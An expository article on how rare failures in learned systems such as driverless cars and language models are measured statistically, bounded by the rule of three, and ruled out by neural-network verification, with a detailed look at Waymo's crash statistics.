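# Rare failures in learned systems: how they are proved absent, measured, searched for and priced

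## What a failure rate is and why small ones are hard to know

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. The software that steers a driverless car is one, and so is a language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers usually cannot train such a system so that it never fails, but they can often make its failures rare. A system that fails once in a million uses raises different questions from one that fails once in ten, namely how anyone could know that the rate is so low and whether it is low enough. Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants faced both questions before machine-learning researchers did, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

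### Counting failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives the usual definitions in computing. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. This can happen because the system breaks its specification (the precise statement of which outputs are correct for which inputs) or because the specification describes the job badly. The cause of a failure is a fault, which can lie dormant for years before something triggers it.

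Learned systems often lack a complete specification. Nobody has fully written down what it means to drive well or to answer a question harmlessly, so somebody has to decide what counts as a failure before measuring how often it happens. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that the same model gets a higher harm rate under a stricter judge that flags borderline answers.

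A failure rate is the probability of a failure per use, or the expected number of failures per hour or per mile. The appropriate unit depends on the system's job. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) compares software that shuts down a nuclear reactor with flight-control software. The shutdown software acts only when called on, so its requirement is a probability of failure per demand, which is $10^{-3}$, or one in a thousand, for the Sizewell B plant in England. Flight-control software runs all the time, so its requirement is a rate per flight hour, for example $10^{-9}$, or one failure per billion hours.

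To estimate how often a system will fail, you need both its failure rate and its exposure, which is the number of uses, hours or miles it accumulates in a given period. A shutdown system that fails once in a thousand demands, and gets one demand a year, should fail about once in a thousand years. A chatbot with the same failure rate and a million queries a day should fail about a thousand times a day.

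Then there is severity, the amount of harm that one failure does. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, keeps failure and harm apart, because something may catch a failure before it reaches anyone. The expected loss per use is a product of three factors:

$$E[\text{loss}] = P(\text{failure}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{failure}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{harm and failure}]$$

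Suppose, with invented figures, that an automated agent grants a wrongful refund once in 10,000 requests, a later check misses one in ten of these, and those it misses cost 200 dollars on average. The expected loss is the product of the three figures, which is a fifth of a cent per request, or 2,000 dollars per million requests. Halving any one of them halves the loss, so improving the check can reduce it as much as improving the agent. The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it needs no empirical test, though the method as a whole has not had one. The formula covers only harm that comes through a failure and that someone can put on a numerical scale.

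### The mix of inputs

A system's failure rate depends on the situations in which people use it. The operating distribution is the list of those situations and how often each occurs; software engineers call it the operational profile. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) defines the failure rate of an image classifier as the probability that it misclassifies the next random input. If $Op(x)$ is the probability of input $x$, and $I(x)$ is 1 when the classifier gets $x$ wrong and 0 otherwise, the failure rate is the sum of $I(x)\,Op(x)$ over all inputs, or the integral if the inputs are continuous.

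A system's failure rate depends on how often it meets each kind of case. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 1 pedestrian in 100 at night and 1 in 10,000 by day. On a test set that is half night scenes, its failure rate is about 0.5%. In a town where only 5% of encounters happen at night, the same detector's failure rate is about 0.06%, more than eight times lower. Testers can correct for this difference if they know how often each kind of scene occurs in the test set and in use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) does this by sorting test cases into classes and reweighting each class by its modelled probability in use. The correction isn't possible when the frequencies in use are unknown. Littlewood notes that people speak loosely of a program's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment.

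### Where the chance comes from

It may seem odd to speak of the probability that software will fail, because software does not wear out as a brake pad does. Two pads from the same factory wear differently, so it is natural to ask how likely one is to fail this year. A conventional program that fails on some input, by contrast, will fail on that input every time until someone repairs the fault. The same holds for a trained classifier, whose faults lie in the numerical parameters it learned in training, which stay fixed until someone retrains it.

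The randomness comes from the inputs. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, compares inputs to balls in an urn, with many balls for each common input and few for each rare one. The balls that make the software fail are fixed in advance, but we can't predict when the next one will be drawn. Littlewood concludes from this that design faults call for the same probabilistic measures as hardware faults, even if the faults themselves are deterministic.

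Some faults appear very rarely. In a set of IBM problem reports that Littlewood cites, about a third of the faults would each appear roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

Language models add a second source of chance. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and in most uses the software draws one at random, so the same prompt can lead to a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. $I(x)$ in the formula above can then be a probability between 0 and 1. Kaur cites an example from the published documentation of Anthropic's language model Claude 2. Testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had drawn a response worse than a standard refusal. On one of those four, the model failed in only about half of its samples. Four in 328 is the failure rate per prompt, but users receive individual responses, and the failure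 rate per response can't be calculated from what Anthropic published.

### Many uses

Suppose that each use fails with probability $p$, and that uses are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds for the next. One use goes well with probability $1-p$. Two in a row go well with probability $(1-p)^2$, and $n$ in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one failure in $n$ uses is whatever remains:

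$$P(\text{at least one failure}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

A language model that fails once in a million queries, $p = 10^{-6}$, and answers a million queries a day has an expected $np = 1$ failure per day. The chance of at least one failure in a day is $1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or about 63%. It is below 100% because the failures are spread unevenly across days by chance. Roughly 37% of days will have none, 37% exactly one, and 26% two or more. Over a week, the chance of at least one failure passes 99.9%.

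If the same model were a hundred times more reliable, with $p = 10^{-8}$, the chance of at least one failure on a given day would drop to about 1%, but over a year it would still be about 97%. An operator can therefore be almost certain to see a failure even when the rate looks negligible for one user.

### What a clean record supports

The same formula, run backwards, gives the evidence that a failure-free test provides. Suppose a system has come through $n$ independent trials without a failure. Its true rate could still be above zero, since a system with a small $p$ will often pass. The conventional question is how large $p$ could be before such a clean run would have been a surprise, with "surprise" meaning a chance of 5% or less. That limit solves

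$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Take natural logarithms of both sides: $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -2.996$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$, so $np \approx 3$ and

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ failure-free trials is about $3/n$. The exact bound is $1-0.05^{1/n}$, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for small medical trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported complication rates of zero. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without cutting a bile duct can rule out only rates above about 3% with 95% confidence.

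Turned round, the rule gives the number of clean trials that a claim needs.

| Failure rate to support | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ (1 in 100) | 299 | 459 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| $10^{-6}$ (1 in a million) | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| $10^{-7}$ | 30 million | 46 million |
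| $10^{-8}$ | 300 million | 460 million |
| $10^{-9}$ (1 in a billion) | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

Showing that a failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. Whether that is practical depends on how long each trial takes. Ashmore describes a test rig for a small control algorithm that ran 320 cases a second on a single processor core. At that speed, the 4.6 million trials needed for a rate of one in a million take about four hours. If each trial is an hour of operation, a rate of one in a billion takes three billion hours to show, or about 340,000 years on one machine. For this reason, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, judged in 1993 that nobody could quantify the reliability of life-critical real-time software.

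Many safety tests of language models are near the top of the table. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. By Kaur's calculation, a model that fails on one in 1,000 such prompts would pass the whole set without a failure 59% of the time, and one that fails on one in 10,000 would pass 95% of the time. The set is large enough to detect a failure rate of one in 100, because a model with that rate would pass only 0.5% of the time.

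The rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate, which is easy to mistake for an estimate. Drug regulators use it for side effects that no trial has shown, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make some side effects seem more common than they are. Estimating how often a language model gives an output too rare to have appeared in any test takes other methods. A system also has to be much better than the claimed rate to have a good chance of passing the test. If its true failure rate is exactly one in a million, it has only a 5% chance of getting through the three million trials without a failure. The chance is 22% if its failure rate is half that, and 74% if it is a tenth.

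The trials also have to be independent. Test prompts often come in families, such as 25 rewordings of one request, and a model that handles the first wording will probably handle the others. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of prompts $n$ by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the size of a family and $\rho$ is the correlation within it. With $m = 25$ and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones.

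### Averages, worst cases and stakes

Average-case performance is the average over the operating distribution, while worst-case performance is performance on the worst input that could occur, however rare. An input that turns up once in a billion uses hardly changes the average, but it can determine the worst case by itself. A commuter choosing a daily route cares about the average and will accept a road that jams twice a year if it is quick otherwise. The same person going to the airport may prefer a slower train that is never more than ten minutes late.

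Which of the two matters depends largely on the stakes. In a low-stakes setting, a few bad decisions do little harm, and only the total over a long period matters. A bad film recommendation wastes an evening, for example, and the developers can collect complaints and retrain the system long before such failures add up to serious harm. In a high-stakes setting, a single failure can do irreversible or intolerable harm, as when a driverless car turns across oncoming traffic. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) gives a driving example in which any failure probability above $10^{-8}$ per mile makes the expected return negative, so one crash cancels the benefit of about 100 million uneventful miles.

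Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, define a high-stakes setting by both a measure of average performance on the intended task and a notion of catastrophic failure that the system must avoid in use. Their goal is to avoid even one such failure. They suppose that a developer could pay people to examine a few tens of thousands of outputs closely during training, but not the hundreds of millions that follow in deployment. By the formulas above, keeping the chance of any failure in 100 million uses down to 1% requires a failure rate of about $10^{-10}$. Finding no failures in 30,000 outputs supports an upper bound of only $10^{-4}$. That is a million times too high, a gap too large to close by hiring more checkers.

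Developers have four main ways to deal with that gap. They can measure the failure rate down to the lowest level that trials on realistic inputs can measure. They can prove mathematically that no input within a stated set can make the system fail. They can search for inputs that cause failures, by hand or with an algorithm, and train the system until it handles them. Or they can accept that some failures will happen and limit the harm each one does.

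## The case for measuring failure rates statistically

Supporters of measurement care about a system's failure rate because it determines how many people the system will hurt. They want a driverless car's failure rate on the streets where it drives, since that is where it injures people, and the surest way to find that rate is to let the car drive there and count its failures. Real streets include situations that the designers of a simulation didn't think of, and all situations occur there in their true proportions.

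Some engineering standards for conventional safety-critical systems already accept evidence from observed operation, under the name "proven in use". Machine learning makes this evidence more important. Engineers traditionally gain much of their confidence in a program by checking its design, but Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) note in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that most established ways of doing so fail for learned components. More of the argument for safety then has to rest on observed operation. The main objection is that establishing a very low failure rate this way takes too long.

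### How long the test would take

In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out the times for aircraft. Designers of life-critical systems have usually aimed at a failure probability between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$ for a flight of one to ten hours. Take a probability of $10^{-9}$ over ten hours. If the system fails at a constant rate, with a mean time to failure of $\mu$ hours, its chance of failing within ten hours is $1-e^{-10/\mu}$. Setting that equal to $10^{-9}$ gives

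$$\mu = \frac{10}{-\ln(1-10^{-9})} \approx 10^{10} \text{ hours}$$

One copy of the system would therefore run for an average of ten billion hours before it failed. Testers can run several copies at the same time, which divides the wait by the number of copies.

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
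| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli add that fault-tolerant flight computers cost so much that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. Even the times in the table are too short, because a single failure gives a very poor estimate of a rate.

Faster testing can help when a system receives inputs infrequently. A flight-control program handles about ten inputs a second, so a rig that tests ten inputs a second only keeps pace with real flight. If a system received one input a day, the same rig could test almost a million days' worth of inputs in a day, and the test would take 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli doubt that many real systems allow this, since slow systems tend to do more computing on each input. Someone also has to check whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

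### Extrapolating from repaired faults

Testers normally repair a program when it fails, which lowers its failure rate. One shortcut is to fit a curve to the rate after each repair and use it to predict the rate after the next few repairs. Software engineers call such curves reliability growth models. Butler and Finelli tried one on A1, one of six programs from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan.

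With one bug removed, A1 failed on 98% of its inputs. With two removed it failed on 11%, with three on 0.26%, and with six on 0.077%. A straight line fits the logarithms of the six rates fairly well:

$$\ln p_k = 0.2358 - 1.415\,k$$

where $p_k$ is the failure probability per input after $k$ repairs. On this line, each repair divides the failure rate by about four.

A ten-hour flight has 360,000 inputs, so the requirement of $10^{-9}$ per flight comes to $2.78 \times 10^{-15}$ per input. The line first drops below that value at $k = 24$, so by Butler and Finelli's reckoning the testers have 23 bugs to remove. But they can only remove a bug after it has made the program fail. The 23rd would cause a failure about once in $10^{14}$ inputs, so at ten inputs a second the testers would wait 340,000 years for it. For the other five programs the wait ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Growth models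 are fitted to observed failures, and a program reliable enough to fly produces hardly any.

The calculation also assumes that the line holds for eleven orders of magnitude beyond the last measurement. A1's record gives some reason to doubt this. Each of the last three repairs cut the rate by a factor of only about 1.5, and after the sixth repair the rate was three times what the line predicts. Butler and Finelli also rejected the other usual remedy, a vote among separately written versions of a program, because nobody could show that the versions fail independently.

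### What a clean record can support

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same limit in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what a reasonable person should believe about a program that has run for a while without failing. Suppose that before the test every failure rate seemed equally plausible. After $t$ hours without a failure, the probability that the program will get through a further $s$ hours is

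$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. For a 99% chance of getting through a ten-hour flight, it must first run for 990 hours without failing, which is feasible. For a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ on the same flight, it must first run for $10^{10}$ hours without failing, as Butler and Finelli found.

Engineers who want to claim a lower failure rate than the running time supports need other evidence, such as the quality of the development process or the record of similar products. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining these sources helps, but not enough to establish ultra-high reliability. Engineers can still claim a moderate failure rate and design the rest of the plant or vehicle so that this rate is enough. The requirement for the reactor shutdown software at Sizewell B, one failure in a thousand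 demands, is in this moderate range.

In ordinary Bayesian inference, the assessor expresses outside evidence as a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and then updates it with the test results. When the test produces few or no failures, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on the shape of the prior, but assessors seldom have grounds for specifying the whole distribution. They may choose one for mathematical convenience and so introduce assumptions that nobody has defended.

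Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial description of the assessor's prior beliefs. In the version that Zhao and colleagues apply to driverless cars, the assessor states an engineering goal $\epsilon$, the failure rate the developers tried to achieve, and a confidence $\theta$ that they achieved it. The assessor also gives a lower bound on the failure rate of any car, because some failures, such as burst tyres, don't depend on the software. Infinitely many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the reliability claim after the test.

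For a clean record, the worst prior has only two points. Probability $\theta$ sits exactly at $\epsilon$, since the assessor never claimed that the car beats the goal. The rest sits just above $p$, the failure rate that the assessor hopes to claim. A car there breaks the claim by so little that testing is least likely to expose it. After $n$ clean miles, Bayes's theorem gives the confidence $c$ that the true rate is no higher than $p$:

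$$\frac{c}{1-c} = \frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\left(\frac{1-\epsilon}{1-p}\right)^{n}$$

When $p$ and $\epsilon$ are small, this rearranges to

$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\left[\ln\frac{c}{1-c} - \ln\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\right]$$

Zhao and colleagues set $p$ to the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and $\epsilon$ to a hundredth of that. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets the goal $\epsilon$ needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its death rate is no higher than $p$. An assessor who starts at 50% needs 273 million miles, and one who starts at 10% needs 476 million.

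So prior evidence can save many miles of driving, but only for someone who already has strong reasons to think that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such reasons might come from a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop without any learned component. Engineers can verify the backup by conventional means, then look up how many similar systems, verified in the same way, turned out to be free of dangerous faults. They concede that this may not justify a goal as ambitious as the one in the example. For less demanding uses, such as farm vehicles in closed areas, the distances are short even without prior evidence. Supporting a rate of one failure in 1,000 miles takes fewer than 1,000 clean miles with strong prior evidence, and two to three times as many without it.

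Conservative inference can also require far more miles than a classical test, particularly once failures occur. In one example, a company whose cars have had 43 fatal events wants to claim a death rate 20% below the human rate. A classical test requires 5 billion miles, while conservative inference with $\theta = 0.9$ requires 79 billion.

Changing the car also requires more test driving. If a first version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor is 99% sure that the next version is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own without a death. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the first version did. This is because the assessor started with 90% confidence that the first version met the goal, but has only 80% confidence that the second is no worse than the first.

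Whether an assessment is conservative also depends on what the operator recorded. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a real danger. If the log gives only the total number of failures, an assessor who tries to be conservative can still be dangerously optimistic. Sorting the failures by type takes work, because once the monitor has braked, nobody can observe whether the car would otherwise have crashed. Analysts have to reconstruct that from the data logged before it braked.

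### The miles a driverless car would need

The best-known application of the statistics to driverless cars is a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), asked how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died in crashes, which gives the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If you treat each mile as an independent trial, the formula behind the rule of three gives the number of miles without a death that would show, with 95% confidence, that a car is no more dangerous than the average driver:

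$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

According to GlobalSpec, an engineering publisher, the report assumed a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night, all year, at an average of 25 miles an hour. Such a fleet covers 21.9 million miles a year, so the test would take twelve and a half years, and the fleet would have to complete it without a death.

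Estimating the death rate takes longer than bounding it. If you expect $N$ deaths, the 95% margin of error is about $1.96/\sqrt{N}$ of the total, so estimating the rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale, at least for deaths and injuries.

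*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects to the longer distances. RAND, the driver-assistance company Mobileye and the carmaker Volvo had all used a normal approximation to calculate their figures of billions of miles, and that approximation is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The paper offers a method for zero to ten fatal crashes instead. The figure of 275 million miles does not depend on the approximation because it comes directly from the binomial formula above.

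### Waymo's record

When RAND published its report, the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million autonomous miles. By March 2026, cars run by Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver. Waymo (2026) reported that they had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury. In September Waymo extended the analysis to the end of June, which brought the total to 271.3 million miles and the reductions to 95% and 82%.

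The crash counts behind the percentages are more informative, and can be calculated from the reductions and numbers of avoided crashes that Waymo publishes. The intervals below are Poisson intervals, which are standard for counts of rare events, and are calculated as if the human crash rate were known exactly.

| Outcome, to June 2026 | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
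|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo calculates its own confidence intervals with a binomial method that also allows for chance variation in the human figures. This makes little difference, because the human data cover billions of miles. Almost all of the intervals' width comes from the small number of Waymo crashes, so a 95% reduction based on three crashes is less certain than it looks.

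Results for single cities can be even weaker evidence. Waymo's cars have had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, a 100% reduction from the roughly two expected at the human rate. A fleet of average human drivers would have about a 15% chance of also having none. In Los Angeles, where the human rate implies ten, a record of zero is strong evidence.

The figures have been steady from release to release. Waymo had reported reductions of 92% and 82% at 170 million miles. The agreement is partly due to each release including all the earlier miles. Subtracting Waymo's March totals from its June totals isolates the newest 51 million miles, but only roughly, because the human benchmark also changes a little between releases. In those miles, Waymo's cars had about 27 injury crashes, compared with about 160 implied by the benchmark.

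### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Every reduction in the table depends on the number of crashes expected at the human rate, which has to be estimated because nobody can observe what human drivers would have done on the same trips. Waymo starts from police crash records and state estimates of miles driven in the counties where its cars operate. It includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, and leaves out freeways.

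Waymo then weights the human crash rate in each small area by the share of its own miles driven there, because crash rates are generally higher in dense parts of a city, where a taxi spends much of its time. Testers make the same correction when a test set has a different mix of cases from real use. The human benchmark for injury crashes is much higher in San Francisco, at 6.71 per million miles, than in Los Angeles, at 2.49.

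The unit of counting could also distort the comparison. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles, and both vehicles contribute miles to the total. Nationally, there were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022. Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles, so it has to compare its rate with the national rate for crashed vehicles. Using the crash rate instead would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

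Waymo's crashes are also reported more fully than those of human drivers. Federal rules require Waymo to report even minor contact, while about 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo therefore raises the human injury-crash rate to account for unreported crashes. This correction favours Waymo, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about three-quarters. Waymo does not correct the human rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes, because no good estimate of underreporting exists, so those rates are probably too low.

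Waymo's driving still differs from the human benchmark in some ways. The state figures for miles driven are annual averages, so Waymo cannot match its trips to them by time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. None of the cities in the analysis gets much snow. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, because nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. A study with the reinsurer Swiss Re offers a stricter partial check. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent car models. Waymo says the study is still under peer review.

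### Peer review and critics

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published the method and earlier results, covering 56.7 million miles, in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments*, they found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer suspected serious-injury crashes than human drivers, 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer crashes at intersections. Waymo says its current figures use the same method. Peer reviewers examined only the earlier results, but the crash reports are public, and other researchers can download Waymo's data and redo the calculation.

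Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute said, in a comment that Waymo published, that the company now drives enough miles for direct comparisons with human drivers and that the consistency across cities is reassuring. Quartz, summarising a report in the *Los Angeles Times*, lists three reservations: the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped, severe crashes are few, and much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. The restriction to mapped urban roads limits where the result applies, but it does not make the comparison on those roads wrong, because the benchmark comes from the same areas. The reliance on evidence from Waymo and its partners is harder to address until someone outside the company collects their own data, although false crash reports would expose Waymo to action by the federal regulator.

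In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Phil Koopman objects instead that a low overall failure rate is only part of safety. A new technology can reduce total harm while shifting some of it onto people who were safer before, and a car can drive negligently without hitting anyone. Waymo's figures show no sign of a shift onto pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, whose injury crashes are down by 93%, 86% and 82%. The figures are less useful for judging negligent driving, because crash counts leave out near misses.

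The benefit is also uneven across types of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. They had 88 front-to-rear collisions, compared with 169 expected. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the 88 include cases where a human driver ran into the back of its car.

### What the record says about deaths

At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. A record of that length with no deaths would still fall just short of the 275 million miles needed, according to *Driving to Safety*, to show with 95% confidence that a fleet's death rate is no higher than the national rate. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

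Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and says its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone. The combined category contains roughly three crashes, which could in principle all be fatal or all be non-fatal. If all were fatal, Waymo's death rate would be close to the national rate for human drivers, though that rate is only a rough guide because it includes rural roads and freeways. The large reduction in serious injuries therefore makes a reduction in deaths likely, but does not measure it.

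To fill the gap, Waymo researchers simulated fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, replacing one of the drivers with the Waymo software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on the simulation and the choice of crashes. Counting failures on real roads was supposed to avoid relying on either.

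### Measurement after release

The rule of three shows how quickly the required distance grows as the outcome gets rarer. The table gives the number of miles a car would have to drive without that outcome to show, with 95% confidence, that it does better than human drivers.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
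| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death (national rate) | 0.0109 | 275 million |

A developer with a large test fleet and safety drivers could drive the first two distances before release. The 14 million miles for serious injuries would take RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars about eight months. Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week and covers that distance in less than a month, but it does so with paying passengers on board and the public on the road. Developers can therefore measure moderate failure rates, but they get most of the necessary miles by deploying the system whose safety they are trying to establish.

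The measured rate is also an average of past performance. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group for useful comparisons. No one has measured a new version's crash rate before it goes on the road, so Waymo relies on a separate safety review to decide whether to release it.

Bishop and colleagues proposed a way to limit the risk while evidence accumulates, which Salako and Muhammad call "confidence bootstrapping". The operator starts with a small deployment over a short period, for which even weak evidence can support a good chance of no accident. If none occurs, conservative inference supports a longer or larger deployment, and the process repeats. The early passengers still take an unmeasured risk, but there are few of them.

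## The case for proving that failures cannot occur

Testing cannot establish the very low failure rates that flight software needs, so supporters of formal verification want to replace the tests with a proof. A two-line proof shows that the sum of any two even numbers is even, so nobody needs to test individual pairs. A trained neural network is also a fixed formula, though a very long one, so in principle a proof can cover all of its inputs, including those that rarely occur.

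### Stating the claim

A verification problem consists of a network $f$, a set $X$ of inputs, and a specification, written here as a set $S$ of allowed outputs. The claim to prove is

$$f(x) \in S \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

An input in $X$ that violates the claim is a counterexample. A verifier is a program that tries to settle such claims. It either reports a proof, produces a counterexample, or runs out of time. A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reports a proof or produces a counterexample.

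Much of the research concerns image classifiers. For these, $X$ usually contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount $\epsilon$ in each pixel, and the specification requires the classifier to label them all correctly. This property is called local robustness.

### A proof by hand

Many networks alternate weighted sums with a simple function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A network with one input and two such neurons is small enough to verify on paper:

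$$y = a - b, \qquad a = \text{ReLU}(x), \qquad b = \text{ReLU}(x-0.5), \qquad 0 \le x \le 1$$

Suppose the specification is $y \le 0.75$. You could test a thousand values of $x$ and find no counterexample, but the values in between would still be untested.

The simplest method of proof carries intervals through the network. As $x$ runs from 0 to 1, $a$ stays between 0 and 1, and $b$ stays between 0 and 0.5. The largest possible $a$ minus the smallest possible $b$ is 1, so $y \le 1$. This bound is true but too weak, because the calculation ignores that $a$ and $b$ depend on the same $x$. When $a$ is 1, $b$ is 0.5 rather than the 0 used in the bound.

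We now split the inputs at $x = 0.5$. In the lower half $b$ is zero, so $y = x$, which is at most 0.5. In the upper half both neurons are active, so $y = x - (x - 0.5) = 0.5$. The two halves cover every input, so $y$ never exceeds 0.5 and the specification holds.

The upper half needs the formulas. Intervals alone would again give $y \le 1$, and cutting that half into two quarters would lower the bound only to 0.75. Proving $y \le 0.51$ with intervals would take fifty pieces. That takes little computation with one input, but a small colour image has 3,072 inputs, and cutting each input's range once produces $2^{3072}$ pieces.

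### Linear bounds

Verifiers can often avoid splitting by carrying straight-line bounds through the network in place of intervals. For any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(z)$ is at least $\alpha z$. Applying this to $b$ over the whole range of inputs gives

$$y \le x - \alpha(x-0.5) = (1-\alpha)x + 0.5\alpha \le 1 - 0.5\alpha$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the bound is 1, the same as with intervals. With $\alpha = 0.5$ it is 0.75, which is just enough, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is 0.5, the true maximum. A well-chosen slope therefore proves the claim without any split.

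In a deep network, a verifier does this for every neuron that could be either on (positive) or off (zero), and substitutes the bounds layer by layer until it has a bound on the output in terms of the inputs. This method is called linear bound propagation, and the strongest current verifier, α,β-CROWN, uses it. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), α,β-CROWN tunes the slopes by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting them in whichever direction tightens the bound.

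Even the best choice of slope sometimes fails to prove a true specification. If both neurons in the example move 0.25 to the right, the network computes $y = \text{ReLU}(x-0.25) - \text{ReLU}(x-0.75)$. The maximum is still 0.5, so the network satisfies a new specification, $y \le 0.55$. The neuron with the plus sign needs an upper bound, and the tightest straight line above it is $0.75x$. With that line, the best slope for the other neuron proves only that $y \le 0.5625$, which is too loose.

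Splitting on whether the neuron with the plus sign is off or on proves that $y \le 0.5$. If it is off, $y$ is zero. If it is on, its output is exactly $x - 0.25$, and using the slope-1 lower bound $x - 0.75$ for the other neuron gives $y \le (x-0.25)-(x-0.75) = 0.5$.

Branch and bound automates this. The verifier computes a bound, and if the bound is too weak, it picks an undecided neuron and treats "on" and "off" as separate cases. It bounds each case and splits again where necessary, until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. α,β-CROWN processes many cases at once on a graphics processor. The β in its name refers to a technique for including the on/off conditions in the linear bounds.

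### Why some problems take too long

Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases. A network with 300 neurons has up to $2^{300}$ on/off patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, so anyone is unlikely to find a method that always avoids this growth. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

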